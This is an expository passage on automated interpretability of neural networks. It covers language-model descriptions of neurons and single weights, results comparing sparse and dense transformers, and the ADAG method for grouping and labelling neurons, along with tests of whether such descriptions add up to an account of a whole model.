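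The fit of the surrogates confirms that a network with many parameters doesn't necessarily need a long approximate explanation. For networks with the planted interaction, R² was 0.88 at 353 weights, 0.92 at 3,457 and 0.98 at 38,401, so simple formulas described the largest networks best. All these networks had learned from data produced by a short formula, and the extra parameters evidently didn't make the learned function much more complicated. The results don't show how long explanations must be for networks trained on less orderly data. Even for these networks, a complete explanation would have to include the irregularities that the simple formulas miss.

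Conversely, the explanation of the network that has memorized a million random digits may be easy to find, but it can't be short.

Goworek and colleagues provide the clearest case of an exact short explanation for a fairly large network. Astra had written a Breakout network with 20,486 weights, 815 of them nonzero. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the network into a Python program without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Their account fits in a few lines: the network ignores the bricks, two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

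But this network was certain to have a short explanation, because Astra designed a strategy before choosing the weights. An ordinary trained network isn't built from such a plan, and it uses nearly all of its weights.

When a language model correctly describes a network from its weights, the length of that description is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. A failure doesn't establish whether a short description exists. Astra may have missed the rules of the three new games because it overlooked a short description of those networks, or because there wasn't one. On the benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 16 of the 17 selected problems that GPT-6 Astra had failed, so at least those 16 had an answer that the earlier model missed.

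## Describing a network one part at a time

A language model can explain a network one part at a time by writing a short description of each weight, neuron or group of neurons. Researchers can then test the descriptions separately. Each description is easy to read, but a reader still needs to know how the parts work together.

### Descriptions of neurons

Automated descriptions of neurons began with vision models around 2021 and reached language models by 2023, according to *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which applies the idea to neurons in monkeys' brains. In the usual method for language models, one model reads passages that make a neuron respond strongly and describes what they have in common. A second model uses only this description to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each word of a text. The description scores higher the closer these predictions are to the neuron's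 actual responses.

Early results were poor. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that a 2023 OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Its author, Cammarata, who started that project, now estimates from preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. The two percentages use different standards, and Cammarata warns that the newer one depends on how much weak activity counts.

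Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons in another Qwen model and write the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. That test was fairly easy because it used random text for comparison, and most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron's subject. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and put back activity simulated from its description. For strong activity, this undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.

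### A rule for each weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe single weights in four small language models. Two of the models were sparse, meaning that training had forced 98% to 99% of their weights to zero. The other two were dense, with no such restriction. For each nonzero weight in a sample, the procedure was:

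1. Set the weight to zero, run the original and altered models on the same text, and measure how far their predictions diverge at each token.
2. Collect the positions that account for 90% of the total divergence, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Show these to a language model, which writes a short Python function stating where the weight matters. Repeat this to get 100 candidate rules.
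4. Score the candidates and keep the best one.
5. Score that rule again on new text.

For one weight in a model trained on Python code, the resulting rule is that the current token is "import" or "from".

The scores use the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Let $\text{CE}_0$ be the loss of the original model and $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. For a rule $f$, let $\text{CE}_f$ be the loss when the weight is present only where the rule holds, and $\text{CE}_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is present only where the rule doesn't hold. Then

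$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_f}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0} \qquad \text{inverse} = \frac{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_{\neg f}}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}$$

Recovery is the share of the damage undone by restoring the weight in the places the rule describes. Inverse is the share undone by restoring it everywhere else instead. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, as the "import" rule does.

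Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404. Restoring the weight where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.3401, while restoring it elsewhere lowers the loss only to 2.3403. Recovery is 0.75 and inverse is 0.25. A rule's overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, so this rule scores 0.75, which is the pass mark.

The rule "this weight always matters" would get a perfect score, because restoring the weight everywhere undoes all the damage. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any rule that holds at more than half the positions in the text. A rule that picked half the positions at random would undo about half the damage and score only 0.5. The limit is still generous, since a rule that covers 40% of all text could pass without being very informative.

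### Sparse and dense models

Some rules chosen as the best of 100 will succeed by luck, so testing them on new text matters. The strictest measure, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its rule reliably passes on average over ten new slices of text.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on one new slice | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
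| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. The sparse model's robust rate is about six times that of the other. For Pythia, nearly all apparent successes did not hold up on new text.

The exact pass rates depend as much on the method as on the networks. Switching the language model that writes the rules changed them by up to 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always had higher rates. The form of the rules also matters. For one weight that helps the Python model predict when a quotation closes, the best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, but a rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. Other weights may fail because their role depends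 on something these rules can't express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

Sparsity probably helps because it concentrates the computation in fewer connections. In a dense network, a weight can take part in many calculations, so removing it may slightly change predictions in many unrelated places, which no short rule describes. One neuron in the Python model that responds to numbers has only nine nonzero input weights, and some of those weights have separate rules for numbers of one, two or three digits. In both sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed the robust test. The Pythia sample contained no weights with an effect that large.

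Dense networks may have some of this structure hidden in them. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) found that neurons in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 behaved almost as usual when only a small subset of the contributions from earlier layers kept their real values and the rest were replaced by their averages.

Forcing weights to zero makes a model perform worse. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't measure the loss, and write only that such a model "retains some language modeling capability". They note that a model with a sparse core and a dense output layer performs better than fully sparse training would allow. A readable sparse model also doesn't explain the dense models that people already use.

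They also point out that most weights in the sparse models have an explanation if zeros are counted, because a zero contributes nothing. But in a model that is 99% zeros, this would be true before anyone wrote a rule. The 15% figure applies to the other 1%, the only weights that affect the model's output.

### When a part matters and what it does

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that these rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. A similar rule for the house-price formula would be "the garden coefficient matters when the home has a garden". That rule would score perfectly, but it omits the size of the effect, £30,000, and even its direction.

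Descriptions of neurons can have the same gap. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in a Llama model that adds "John" to the output in two unrelated cases, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John, but someone who knew what the neuron adds would see what the two cases have in common.

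Removing one part at a time can also miss parts that back each other up. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers and measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones, where zero means no change. With all six neurons present, the figure was 0.06. Removing any single one left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. Removing the neurons only one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered, even though one sentence describes the group well.

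### Describing groups with ADAG

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of neurons automatically. It starts from an attribution graph, a diagram of the neurons that contributed most to a particular output and how they influenced each other. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) showed that graphs of plain neurons can be as small and faithful as graphs of learned features, which once seemed necessary. Learned features are combinations of neurons that a second model extracts.

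ADAG first computes two profiles for each neuron. One shows how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and the other how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely next word. Both multiply a quantity by the rate at which the result changes with it:

$$\text{contribution of } x_i \text{ to } m = x_i \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}$$

For floor area in the house-price formula, this gives 1.2 × area, which is exactly that input's term. In a network, the result is an approximation because the rate of change depends on the other inputs.

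It matters that the first profile covers the whole prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. Rules that use only nearby tokens, such as the rules for single weights, would probably miss much of what happens in the later layers of a model this size.

Next, ADAG groups neurons that are similar in both profiles. It combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. One language model then describes each group's profiles, and another tries to predict the profiles from the description. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

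Arora and colleagues evaluated the descriptions on eight groups that people had assembled by hand for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. An expert and the language models described the same groups.

| Average score | Expert | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the group responds to | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| What the group does to the output | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The language models had an advantage, because their score counts only the best of 20 attempts at each description. Even so, the automatic descriptions seem good enough to replace the manual ones for this task.

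Arora and colleagues then let ADAG form its own groups and removed them one at a time. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", it answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as if it had found the state but not gone on to the capital. Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. These effects fit the labels. Removing most of the other groups barely changed the answer, so this test says little about their labels. (In another experiment, ADAG found groups that influenced whether the model gave harmful medical advice.)

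The method still needs some human judgement. Arora and colleagues chose the number of groups, 64, by hand, and a different number would have produced a different set of descriptions.

A simpler approach may do nearly as well. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave GPT-5 mini short descriptions of a graph's parts and asked it to sort them into groups. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, its groups included one for the intermediate step, such as Texas. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that other researchers had already found, so a label can name a group's subject without explaining the calculation.

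### A catalogue or an account of the whole

If a sparse model had 20,000 nonzero weights and each had a rule of 186 characters, the median length for the Python model, the list would fill well over a thousand pages. In Merry and colleagues' terms, the list would have leaf annotations but no composition annotations.

The Dallas graph does better because its groups combine into a short account, in which the model finds the state and then its capital. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a similar account of how a model continues one sentence about a hungry boy named Jack who "went looking for something to". The parts form a small program that predicts a verb for eating when a hungry character goes looking for something to do. But each account covers only one prompt or one kind of question. Thousands of them would be another catalogue unless the same parts kept reappearing.

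Shilov and colleagues searched for recurring groups of neurons by finding those that often contributed together across ten million prompts, then tested the groups on ten million others. For 10.3% of the new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that accounted for 12 or more layers. The method found thousands of groups, and of those that a language model classified, 42% mainly helped to complete common phrases. So far, the results look more like a catalogue of reusable parts than an explanation of the whole model.

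One sign of a real account is that it stays short as models grow. The evidence on the number of parts is discouraging. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. However, a model can use more parts without needing a longer explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, discuss a task where the model has to work out which of two people received a drink. Larger Pythia models use more components for this task, but the same explanation fits models of every size.

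An account should also look worse when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases where popular methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Running ADAG on such a network would show how much of the apparent order comes from the grouping and labelling.

The most direct test of the descriptions is to use them all together in place of the part of the model they describe. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) did this for one layer of a Pythia model. It replaced the layer with a learned imitation made of many small features, then replaced each feature's activity with a prediction based on its written description. With every feature replaced, the model did about as badly as if the layer had produced no output.

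Tigges and colleagues got their better result, 73%, using newer descriptions and replacing one neuron at a time. Errors that are harmless in one description may add up over thousands, especially if the descriptions leave out how the neurons affect each other. Replacing a whole layer of neurons with simulations from the 2026 descriptions would show whether the descriptions are now good enough to use together.
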